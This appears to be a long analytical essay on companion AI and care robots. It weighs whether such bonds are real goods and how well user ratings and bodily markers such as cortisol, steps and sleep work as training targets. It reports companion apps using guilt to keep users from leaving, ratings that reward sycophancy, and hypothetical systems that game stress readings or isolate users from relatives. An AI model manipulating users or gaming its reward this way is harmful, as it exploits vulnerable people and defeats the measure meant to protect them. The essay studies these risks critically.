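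Walter is 86 and has dementia. He strokes a robotic cat and calls it by the name of a cat that died thirty years ago. When his daughter corrects him, he gets upset, and a few minutes later he has forgotten what she said. He fits Sparrow's description closely, but parts of the objection no longer apply, because he can't have a duty to see accurately what he is no longer able to see. Sparrow and Sparrow propose to judge such robots by asking older people, once fully informed, whether they would prefer them to human carers. Walter can't be fully informed, so his family could only ask what he would have said ten years ago.

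Walter wants his cat and doesn't have it, which is a good reason to deny that he has the relationship he thinks he has, but his comfort still counts. Sparrow and Sparrow grant that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. Other people also arranged his mistake. A daughter who tells him the old cat has come home is lying, while one who puts the robot on his lap and says nothing is not, though she can foresee what he will think. Sparrow objects to that as well. It is uncertain how much comfort she can expect the robot to bring. In *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) found that the robotic seal PARO may help some users but that companion devices can harm others. If Walter's family decides to use the robot, they can justify it by his comfort alone, without claiming that he has a friend.

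### Whether there is anyone on the other side

A bond free of deception could still fall short of friendship because only one party cares. John Danaher, the best-known defender of robot friendship, starts from Aristotle's three kinds of friendship in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Some friendships are valuable because they are useful and some because they give pleasure. In the best kind, often called virtue friendship, two people share values and interests and make each other better. Philosophers commonly add that the friends must be honest with each other, be equals, and meet in varied circumstances.

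*The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (Danaher, 2019) argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends, and that even if they can't, they can fill other roles in our friendships. Critics say that a robot without an inner life can't share anyone's values. Danaher replies that we never see into our human friends' minds either, and that we judge whether they care about us from how they behave over the years. If a robot behaved equally well, he argues, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.

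We have evidence beyond behavior, however. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, points out that an actor's grief may look exactly like real grief, but we discount it because we know he is acting. We also know roughly how a language model works. For current chatbots this reply is convincing. A model trained on human writing, and then on human approval, could produce "I missed you" whether or not it was able to miss anyone, so the words are much weaker evidence of feeling than they would be from a sister. The reply might not hold forever. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, doubts that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities will last, and Sparrow concedes that his own objection would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality.

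Coeckelbergh's relational approach starts with how a being appears to us and how we live with it. It doesn't require us to establish the being's properties, including any inner life, before deciding how to treat it. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker goes further and counts AI systems as persons if they behave in the right ways, for example by supporting others. Prvulovich objects that his bed supports him too, and nobody calls it caring. Words such as "generous" and "kind" already imply something about motives, so a relational account that uses them still makes assumptions about inner life. He makes a similar objection to Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, who require only good intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions for friendship. A good nurse and a grateful patient would meet those conditions without being friends.

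Weber-Guskar disputes that a bond must involve mutual feeling to be good. Parents love a newborn who can't return their love in kind, and some people are devoted to a parakeet. These examples show that a one-sided relationship can be good, but they don't answer Lott and Hasselberger, who argue that a user can't be a friend to a machine, whatever the machine feels. Being someone's friend means caring about her good for her own sake, which makes sense only if she has a good of her own. A camel has one, since its heart and lungs serve the camel's own life. A car can be in good or bad condition, but only by the standard of what people want cars for. Even a collector who cherishes a car he never drives values it for its beauty or history, not for the car's sake. The newborn and the parakeet have a good of their own, as the camel does, so they don't show that a user can be a friend to a chatbot,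 which Lott and Hasselberger think has no more good of its own than a car.

Unlike cars, chatbots present a character who seems to have wishes. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practice on it. When the software is working well, the character is miserable. A user who longs to cheer the character up is caring about a fictional person.

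The argument depends on the claim that software has no good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger derive this claim from the difference between tools and organisms, though they leave open whether only living things can have a good of their own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that several leading theories of mind and welfare, taken together, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. Someone who thinks that welfare depends on desires, and that some software has desires, could accept everything Lott and Hasselberger say about friendship but still reject their conclusion about machines.

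### Feeling heard, attachment and care

Psychologists study the bond from the user's side. Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, holds that people under stress seek out someone who makes them feel safe. Attachment to someone has four usual signs: wanting to stay close to them, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to go out and do things. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, finds all four among users of companion apps, although he considers the evidence for the last tentative. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and only the loss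 of a pet ranked higher. De Freitas attributes much of the comfort to "feeling heard," the sense that someone has understood and responded.

Users' feelings seem to be real, but they can't show that the relationship is good in itself. De Freitas notes that people also form attachments to objects and to celebrities who have never heard of them, so people can show signs of attachment whether or not anyone reciprocates. Feeling heard has the same limitation. A lonely man can sincerely feel heard by a swindler, and his sincerity doesn't make us think better of the swindler. Settling the matter would require evidence about the machine, which a questionnaire for users can't supply.

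People also want to look after others. De Freitas argues that companion apps exploit this by simulating needs. An audit of five major platforms found that all of them used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who logs off then gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas suggests that caring for the app may take the place of caring for other people, but researchers have not tested this yet.

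Sparrow and Sparrow explained in 2006 why designers would be tempted to simulate needs in robots. Friends and pets hold our interest partly because they have their own, often inconvenient, needs, while a robot's selling point is that its owner can switch it off. Designers, including Hyodol's, have since done this. The doll may well make its owner feel needed, but if Lott and Hasselberger are right, she isn't actually needed, because nobody is better off for her care.

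### What each answer would mean for training

Suppose Ruth used to spend three hours a week on the phone with her sister, and now spends two, plus five with her companion system. If the bond with the system is a full relational good, her total has risen from three hours to seven, and the developer should be pleased, but if it is not a relational good at all, her total has fallen to two.

A middle view is that the bond is a partial good. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, holds that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with robots. If an hour with the system is worth a fraction *w* of an hour with her sister, Ruth's total is 2 + 5*w*. She gains overall if *w* is more than 0.2, meaning that an hour with the system is worth more than 12 minutes with her sister. Because the system is always available and her sister is not,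 even a modest *w* can outweigh a real loss of human contact.

A single weight also treats different kinds of goods as one. Weber-Guskar, who defends bonds with machines, lists what they can't provide: the understanding of someone who has felt something similar, moral recognition, and the knowledge that the other person could leave and has chosen to stay. More time with the system doesn't supply any of these. The goods it can provide, on her account, include entertainment, distraction, steady attention and a sense of not being alone. Most of these are hedonic, so the developer has already counted them if she measures how Ruth feels. Likewise, if the value of Danaher's pleasure friendships lies in the pleasure, counting them again as friendship counts the pleasure twice.

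For current systems, a developer has little reason to give the bond any weight of its own. Including it would reward the system for taking up more of Ruth's time, and little would be lost without it. If the developer still suspects that the bond is worth something, she can use it to choose between two versions of the system that leave Ruth's human relationships equally strong.

A system can still help friendships without being a friend. Danaher suggests that when one person depends on another for care, the inequality hinders their friendship, and that a robot could take over some of the care. A daughter who no longer has to manage her father's pills during visits might have more time to talk with him.

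## Training toward what people report

A developer who doesn't value the bond in itself can still take into account how it makes Ruth feel. The obvious way to find out is to ask her, but her answer depends a good deal on when she is asked.

### When to ask

After a reply, the app can ask Ruth for a thumbs-up to record whether she liked it. When she closes the chat, it can ask about her mood. At the end of the month, a researcher can send her a questionnaire about her life over the past few weeks, and in the spring ask whether she regrets anything she did on the app's advice.

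Researchers already have good questionnaires for the monthly question. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 consists of five statements, such as "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me." People mark how often each was true over the last two weeks, from 0 for "at no time" to 5 for "all of the time." Researchers add the five answers and multiply the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100 (WHO, 2024). A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and is a reason to look further. If Ruth answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3, her total is 13 and her score is 52. If one answer were one step lower, she would score 48, below the cutoff, so the scale is more useful for averages over many people than for tracking one person from month to month. In *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, a 2015 systematic review, Topp and colleagues judged the scale adequately valid for measuring outcomes in clinical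 trials, although one of them, Per Bech, had developed it.

The other four statements are about feeling cheerful, calm, active and rested. None mentions other people, so the contented man who sees nobody could score 100. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives as a whole, which is what life-satisfaction theorists care about. The PERMA Profiler covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion, so a list theorist would probably prefer it. Anderson and colleagues recommend both scales for studying whether a system supports long-term wellbeing. A developer who chooses one of these scales also partly chooses a theory of welfare.

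### The case for asking

Ruth knows how she feels better than her daughter or doctor does, and better than anyone could tell from a wristband. Asking her also lets her answer by her own standards, which matters to anyone who thinks a good life is one the person herself endorses. Collecting ratings takes little time or money, too. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,996 people gave more than 37,000 ratings on each question they answered after a chat. Among the other possible training targets, only engagement yields data as quickly.

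A user can tell that she feels calmer this month, but she may not know why, and she can't observe how she would have felt without the system. If a developer asks whether the system has made her calmer, she has to guess. A developer who wants to know the cause can randomly assign users to different versions of the system, ask them only how they feel, and compare the groups.

### Four weeks with a warmer or a colder model

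Kirk and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They trained a steering vector, which is a direction in a language model's internal activity. Adding it to Llama-3.1-70B while the model runs makes the replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, with more humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it makes the replies colder. They tested five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged, with about 400 people at each strength. They also randomized whether people talked about their own emotional lives or about UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

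A separate group of 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session with the model and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week group, so comparisons between the two groups are suggestive at best. Comparisons between strengths, topics and memory settings within a group do support causal conclusions.

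After every conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm versions' lead narrowed from 11 points to 4, because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19. The decline for the warm versions is an example of habituation, in which a response fades as its cause is repeated. If people had just been tiring of the study, they would have marked the cold versions down too. Warm and cold versions scored about the same for helpfulness throughout.

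The warm versions were still rated higher after four weeks, so a developer who waited for the later ratings would also have chosen them. If both trends had continued in a straight line, they would have met after about eleven more sessions, but the trial didn't run that long.

Ratings rose with warmth only up to a strength of about +0.5 and fell at +1, where people may have found the displays of emotion excessive for a machine. Attachment to the model peaked at the same moderate strength. A developer who adjusts a system's warmth until users like it best would therefore unintentionally choose roughly the setting that makes them most attached to it. Commercial models were already close to that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year, with the median 2025 model matching a strength of +0.28.

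### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually occur together, but not always. In Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use can strengthen wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades. In a milder case, someone keeps reloading a news site that no longer interests him. A rating from 0 to 100 mostly measures liking, while a count of return visits comes closer to measuring wanting, so a developer who sees many visits can't infer that people enjoy them.

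To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6 points higher, out of 100, with warm versions of the model than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Yet people's sense that the model understood them, which was 10 points higher with the warm versions, declined over the month.

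The researchers then classified each person by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of people, and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, the pattern that resembles dependence. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. People who used a warm version and talked about their emotional lives came closest to how people use companion systems. Among them, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold version.

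These figures are not rates of addiction, because wanting was measured with a single statement about sadness at parting, which people also feel about friends and good holidays and which is not the same as craving. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. The classification also counted any rise or fall, so someone whose enjoyment had barely dipped could be placed in the worrying group. The extra cases among users of warm versions are harder to dismiss, because people were randomly assigned to versions and both groups answered the same question. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely, out of 100, to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on those plans a month later.

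### Better moods without better wellbeing

Conversations with the warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood than those with the cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. Before and after the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues gave people the WHO-5 and short scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact, then combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health. If the small improvements in mood had added up, they should have appeared in these scores.

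Emotional and social health did not differ between the warm and cold versions. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation is the typical spread between one person and another. These narrow intervals are consistent with only a very small average effect of warmth in a cross-section of the public over four weeks.

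Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result concerns warmth, not chatbots in general. The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives scored 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end than those who discussed policy. The policy group also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than comparable people who had only one session, while the emotional group scored about the same as its one-session counterpart. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than a harm, but that interpretation depends on the comparison with one-session participants, which they did not randomize.

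People can act on advice, so it might have a more lasting effect than warmth. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between groups, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The chatbot also gave the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

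The people who had discussed personal problems gained no more than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, on a wellbeing score drawn from ten questionnaires. Right after the chat they scored slightly lower than the control group, perhaps because hobbies are easier to think about than personal problems, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't say whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. They do report that the lift from chatting about hobbies had faded by the follow-up, leaving people roughly where they started.

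Within each group, the people who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This doesn't establish that the advice caused the improvement, because nobody was randomly assigned to follow or ignore it, and the pattern was at least as strong for advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that some people may report following the advice and feeling better because they think the study expects it. When the researchers asked people directly whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, whichever subject they had discussed. Ruth has no special authority on causal questions like this one.

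### Standards, manners and missing answers

Habituation changes how people feel, but their standards can also shift, so that they rate the same feeling differently. If Ruth rates her evenings 4 out of 5 in both March and June, she may be equally content, or she may have come to expect less from an evening. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Ratings of its competence and usefulness, and of how close people felt to it, rose from day to day, even when the chatbot kept no memory of them. People may have learned to use it better or become easier to please, and the ratings alone don't show which. At least some of their standards had shifted, since after the five days they found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things.

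People also misjudge their own behavior. In the same trial, participants whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did not report disclosing more about themselves than the others did. But when Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal disclosures in participants' messages, the number rose faster in that group.

Politeness may also inflate ratings. In a 2000 paper that Kirk and colleagues cite, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply social courtesies to computers without thinking about it. Ruth might give a system that has just consoled her a better score than she would give it in an anonymous survey. If people were equally polite to every version, the extra points would cancel out when a developer compared them. But people are probably more polite to a version that seems to have feelings, which would bias the comparison toward warmth.

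Kirk and colleagues looked for a measure that required people to give something up. At the end of the study, people could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after four weeks as after a single session, which suggests more than reflexive courtesy, although again the researchers did not randomize that comparison. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so goodbyes can't measure affection alone.

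Finally, some people don't answer surveys. Suppose 100 people start using a system, and after three months 60 feel better and 40 feel worse. If 54 of the 60 complete the survey but only 16 of the 40 do, the developer will see that 77% of respondents feel better. A system trained on those answers could raise its score by driving unhappy users away. A trial can partly protect against this by keeping everyone in the analysis. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of the wellbeing app Flourish with outcomes at two, four and six weeks, included all participants no matter how much they had used the app. People who lost interest in the app are still counted this way, provided that they fill in the questionnaires. Thumbs-up ratings miss users who have deleted the app, because they can no longer give them.

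### What a system can learn from each report

Ratings of single replies can teach a system to answer the question, be clear, and stop rambling, but they also reward sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for work such as coding or summarizing, where the user can judge the result on the spot. These ratings are much less useful for personal advice. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who asks repeatedly about a love interest's ambiguous behavior and hears each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may deserve its thumbs-up, and a rater who sees only one at a time has no reason to mark it down, but months later the person could still wish she had faced the truth sooner.

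Data from a deployed assistant point the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The ratings covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give one, so the result may not hold for the majority who don't. However, companies that collect thumbs-ups get them from this same self-selected group.

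A mood rating covers a whole conversation, so it can help a developer notice that people leave a certain kind of chat upset. But maximizing it would reward changing the subject. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people felt better right after discussing hobbies than after discussing their problems, but two or three weeks later the topic made no difference. A system trained on mood after a chat would learn to steer Ruth away from her worries about her sister and toward her garden. Comparing moods only between chats on the same subject would remove that incentive, but the system could still soothe her instead of helping her decide whether to call.

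Scales such as the WHO-5 are a better match for what most people mean by wellbeing, but the credit-assignment problem means they can't be used to score single replies. A developer can still use such a scale to choose between finished versions of a system, by giving each version to a random group of users and keeping the one whose users score higher afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations, she would need about 6,300 users in each group, or fewer if she adjusts for their starting scores. She would also need a different measure to check the system, because a scale used to choose the version is no longer a held-out measure.

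Regret can reveal mistakes that users liked at the time. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and later complained that the words weren't their own. The Decoder reports that approval was below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's scripts or value judgments. If a user regrets a message to her husband, the developer can look at the specific advice behind it, which a drop in her WHO-5 score would not identify. The developer learns much less when users report no regret, as Parfit's evening with *King Lear* illustrates. Regret also takes time to develop, and Akbulut and colleagues asked about it after only five days, when they found no difference between their groups.

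Anderson and colleagues propose collecting such delayed reports from users who opt in, using them at first only to evaluate systems, and training on them once researchers have validated them. The order matters because a system could lower reported regret either by giving Ruth better advice or by spending the following weeks assuring her that she had been right not to call her sister. She would answer less politely if a researcher asked the question instead of the app, but that would not undo the persuasion.

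## Training toward physiological markers

Bodily measurements appeal to researchers partly because they don't depend on what a person says. A companion system might persuade a user to report fewer regrets, but that alone wouldn't lower the cortisol in her saliva. The measurements still need interpreting, because they can be much the same in good circumstances and bad ones.

### What the markers measure

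Many of these markers reflect activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger. According to *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), when someone feels threatened, the heart beats faster and more evenly, blood moves away from the hands and feet, and the sweat glands open. The adrenal glands also release cortisol, a hormone that frees up energy.

| Marker | What it measures | What else changes it |
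|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | A stress hormone; saliva reflects recent minutes, hair reflects months | Time of day, exercise, illness, steroid medicines |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Movement, fitness, caffeine, heart medicines |
| Heart-rate variability | How much the gap between beats varies; it usually falls under stress | Age, breathing, posture, fitness |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, which increases with arousal | Heat, pleasant excitement |
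| Blood pressure | The force of blood on the artery walls | Posture, medicines, nervousness about the test |
| Sleep and movement | Motion at the wrist or arm, often combined with pulse | Pain, illness, the routines of a care home |
| Facial expression | Movements of the facial muscles | Politeness, culture, diseases that stiffen the face |

Of these markers, sleep is probably the most closely related to wellbeing, since people who sleep badly for weeks usually feel worse and cope less well. Skin conductance is much less closely related, since it shows that a person is aroused, which could mean fear or excitement.

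### The case for measuring bodies

Wearable devices collect data far more often than people would answer questions. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes a Garmin wristband that detects the pulse with a light sensor. Every three minutes, an algorithm turns heart-rate variability into a stress score from 0 to 100, for up to 480 scores a day, skipping periods when the wearer is moving about. A developer could match a change in the score to the companion's reply just before it, which would ease the credit-assignment problem.

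Most markers are also hard to fake, though smiles are an obvious exception. Ruth may rate her system generously out of politeness, but she can't lower her blood pressure to be polite.

The best argument for markers is that they can be measured in people like Walter, who has dementia and couldn't complete a wellbeing questionnaire. His nurses could rate his mood, but that takes time, and they would miss whatever happened while they were out of the room. He would only need to keep an armband on to have his markers recorded.

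### PARO, blood pressure and stress hormones

Much of the physiological research on companion robots concerns PARO, a robotic seal that moves and cries when people stroke it. Some early results were encouraging. For *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (2004), Wada, Shibata and colleagues brought PARO to 23 women aged 73 to 93 at a day center for five weeks. Urine tests measured two groups of hormone products, one linked to stress and the other to recovery from it, and the balance shifted toward recovery after PARO arrived. But Shibata had developed the robot. The researchers also compared the women only with their own earlier results, so anything else that changed at the center could explain the shift.

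Robinson, MacDonald and Broadbent (2013), in *Physiological effects of a companion robot on blood pressure of older people*, measured the blood pressure of 21 care-home residents before, during and after time with PARO, a robotic seal. They excluded four who ignored the robot, so their findings apply at most to residents who take to it. Among the other 17, blood pressure fell while they had PARO. Sitting quietly can also lower blood pressure, but it wouldn't explain why the diastolic reading (the pressure between beats) rose again once the robot was gone.

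Trials with a comparison group have given mixed results. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial by Petersen and colleagues in which 35 people with dementia had PARO sessions for 12 weeks and 26 others received standard care. Pulse rate fell in the PARO group, but Lu and colleagues rated the trial's quality as low.

In *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia*, Liang, Piroth and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 30 pairs, each a person with dementia and their caregiver, to six weeks with PARO or to standard care. They found no difference in blood pressure, heart rate, or cortisol in saliva or hair. Yet observers at the day centers recorded happy expressions 82% of the time in the PARO group and 57% in the standard-care group. The trial was too small to rule out an effect on stress, since the hair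 analysis covered only 17 people. Still, a developer who judged PARO by cortisol alone would have reached a different conclusion from one who judged it by facial expressions alone.

A physiological marker can move in an unexpected direction while people report feeling better. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek (2020) applied painful heat to the forearms of 83 healthy young adults, 63 of whom also met PARO. Those who met the robot reported less pain and more happiness than at the start. But their levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with affection and attachment, fell, although touch between people tends to raise them. A system trained to raise oxytocin would have learned to avoid sessions that people enjoyed.

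### The Queensland armbands

In the largest of these studies, *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked residents with dementia to wear a motion-sensing armband for 24 hours at a time, as part of a trial in 28 Queensland care homes. Some homes gave residents 15 minutes with PARO three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Others gave them a PARO with its robotics disabled, and the rest continued with usual care. The armbands recorded steps, physical activity, lying down and sleep before the sessions began, in weeks 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended.

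| Average daytime steps | Before | Week 10 | Week 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARO (67 people) | 323 | 156 | 154 |
| Disabled PARO (55) | 149 | 160 | 167 |
| Usual care (53) | 386 | 487 | 529 |

By week 10, the PARO group's step count had fallen by 269 steps relative to usual care (95% interval 37 to 501). About 100 of those steps came from the usual-care group walking more. Moyle and colleagues had decided in advance to count less movement as an improvement, because restlessness and wandering are common signs of agitation in dementia. A physiotherapist trying to keep the same residents walking would have counted it as a decline. Moyle and colleagues acknowledge that movement is generally good for health, but add that more of it isn't always appropriate for people with dementia.

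The residents might have been walking less because they were calm, bored or sedated. Drowsiness is unlikely, because the PARO group's daytime sleep went from 1.5 hours to 1.4 between the start and week 10, their time lying down also fell, and drug use didn't change significantly in any group. The residents seem to have been upright and awake but moving less, which could mean they were content with the seal or had nothing to do. Nobody recorded what they were doing during the 24 hours. Video showed less agitation with PARO than with usual care, but a standard agitation scale showed no difference, so the trial's other evidence doesn't settle the matter.

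By week 15, PARO had been gone for five weeks and the group still averaged only 154 steps, which makes calm a less convincing explanation. Fifteen-minute sessions might have such a lasting effect, but a decline in the ability to walk would explain the low count at least as well, and the researchers checked mobility only at the start.

The result is also statistically fragile. The PARO group's combined daily step count was about 11,000 lower at week 10 than at the start, and two or three active residents who stopped walking could account for nearly all of the drop. Three of the 30 comparisons between groups at week 10 met the usual threshold for significance, but chance alone would produce one or two.

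The armbands failed most often with the people they were meant to help. Many residents wouldn't keep them on, some armbands got lost, and others recorded unreliably. Only 42% of the 415 residents had enough daytime data to include. Liang and colleagues had similar trouble because some people with dementia couldn't give saliva samples and others had too little hair to sample.

### One bodily state, several emotions

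A person's face doesn't reliably show what they feel, even though it seems a more direct guide than their step count. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, reviewed the published evidence and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the same person may express anger in many ways, expressions of anger vary across cultures and situations, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. Software that correctly identifies a scowl may therefore be wrong to infer anger.

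Wearables have the same problem with stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave Garmin watches to 781 students for three months and asked them four times a day how they felt. According to the University of Marburg's *new publication about ema*, the watches tracked sleep well but were only weakly related to reported stress and fatigue, and a watch can't distinguish stress from pleasant excitement. In a study by Van der Mee and colleagues, summarized in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, the Garmin stress score was associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not with the agitated negative moods most buyers would expect it to measure.

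Some studies report much better accuracy. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists a study of 32 schoolteachers in which models fitted to each person identified stress levels with up to 94% accuracy from heart rate and 100% from skin conductance. The teachers were in a lecture, taking an exam or recovering, so the models only had to distinguish a few very different situations. The task is harder over longer periods in ordinary life. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* describes a study of 168 office workers in which a wristband system predicted with 69% accuracy whether stress had risen or fallen, compared with 50% for random guessing.

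Both systems learned from people's reports of their own stress. If Ruth's standards shift or she misjudges her week, a model trained on her answers will learn the error. Such a model can estimate her stress for the hours when nobody asked about it, but it isn't an independent check on her reports. Walter can't report his stress, so a developer would have to use a model trained on other people and hope that his body responds to stress as theirs do.

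### Bodily signals as a reward

McDuff and Kapoor showed in 2018 that a machine can learn from a human pulse. Four people drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each with a sensor on one finger. When a driver was startled or anxious, the pulse wave narrowed, often before a collision. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the wave from the view through the windshield, then used its predictions to help train a self-driving car. The car's reward was

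*reward* = λ × *task* + (1 − λ) × *predicted pulse*

where *task* measured something like speed or progress toward a goal, and *predicted pulse* was higher when a human driver would have been more relaxed. With λ at 1, the car learned only from the task, and with λ at 0, only from the pulse. A balanced mixture taught it faster than either extreme. The pulse warned the car about walls it had not yet hit, while the task gave it a reason to go anywhere at all.

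More recent work uses brain signals. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles from these signals about as well as it did from a detailed hand-written reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning with signals from nearly all of 12 people, even though the software decoded some of the signals only moderately well. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relates blood flow in the brain to how well an agent is performing.

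These experiments succeeded on tasks with a clear definition of success. A person watching the arm can see whether it put the block in the right place. A companion system has no such clear definition, so the bodily signal would have to define success as well as speed up learning, as in the case of the car with λ at 0.

PARO itself learns this way, in a simple form. Wada and colleagues explain that it assigns a positive value to being stroked and a negative one to being hit, and gradually favors the behaviors its owner strokes it for. This is harmless in a robot that can only wriggle and cry, but a language model has many more ways to get the same result.

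Suppose Ruth's system earns a reward whenever her watch shows low stress. A call with her sister may include an argument, a long laugh and some worry about a hospital appointment, all of which raise her heart rate, while an evening chat about the garden doesn't. Like a system trained on her mood after a chat, this one would favor the garden chat, but it would also learn to discourage the call, and it wouldn't need to represent her sister as a rival to do so. It might also learn to suggest slow breathing whenever a reading was due, because slow breathing raises heart-rate variability within minutes, whatever is happening in the rest of her life. Although Ruth can't easily fake the marker, a system trained on it can learn to produce the reading without the benefit the reading is supposed to indicate.

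Other markers would produce different behavior. A system rewarded for smiles would tell jokes and give compliments. If Walter's robotic cat were rewarded for fewer steps, it would learn to keep him in his chair, which would count as progress under the Queensland scoring. If it were rewarded for more steps, it would send Walter, who is 86 and tired, on walks he didn't want.

### Consent and the law

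Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the others. They also asked residents for spoken agreement before each session with PARO or a version with its robotic features turned off. Walter needs a similar way to refuse a device he wears all day. If he keeps pulling it off, his family should probably treat that as a refusal, even though it leaves a gap in the data. Ruth can consent for herself, but she may not realize that a record of her pulse and sleep could reveal an illness she hasn't told anyone about.

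The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires deployers to inform the people exposed to it. A care home is a workplace, so a camera meant to infer a resident's emotions from his face could fall under the ban if it also did this to his nurses. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as faces, voices and pulse, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from the words she types.

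### Reward, held-out measure or alarm

Physiological markers are a poor choice of reward for a companion system, because training would favor the easiest ways to calm the body, which often involve doing less and seeing fewer people. They are more useful as held-out measures in a randomized trial. Sleep is the best candidate, since watches measure it fairly well and a fall in sleep among users of a new version would be a bad sign under almost any theory of welfare. Step counts and stress scores need a second source, such as an observer who notes what people were doing, and the researchers should state beforehand which combinations would count as harm.

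For someone who can't answer questions, a marker is most useful as an alarm that compares him with his own usual pattern. Many of the alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 100 residents are distressed in a given week, and a monitor classifies 80% of the distressed and 80% of the others correctly. It will flag 8 residents who are distressed and 18 who are not. A nurse can check all 26 with short visits, which the 18 may enjoy. If the monitor's output were used as a reward instead, the same errors would keep shaping how the system behaves. If Walter's daily steps fall by half, someone should go and see him before concluding that the cat has calmed him down.

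## Training toward human connection: what reduces loneliness

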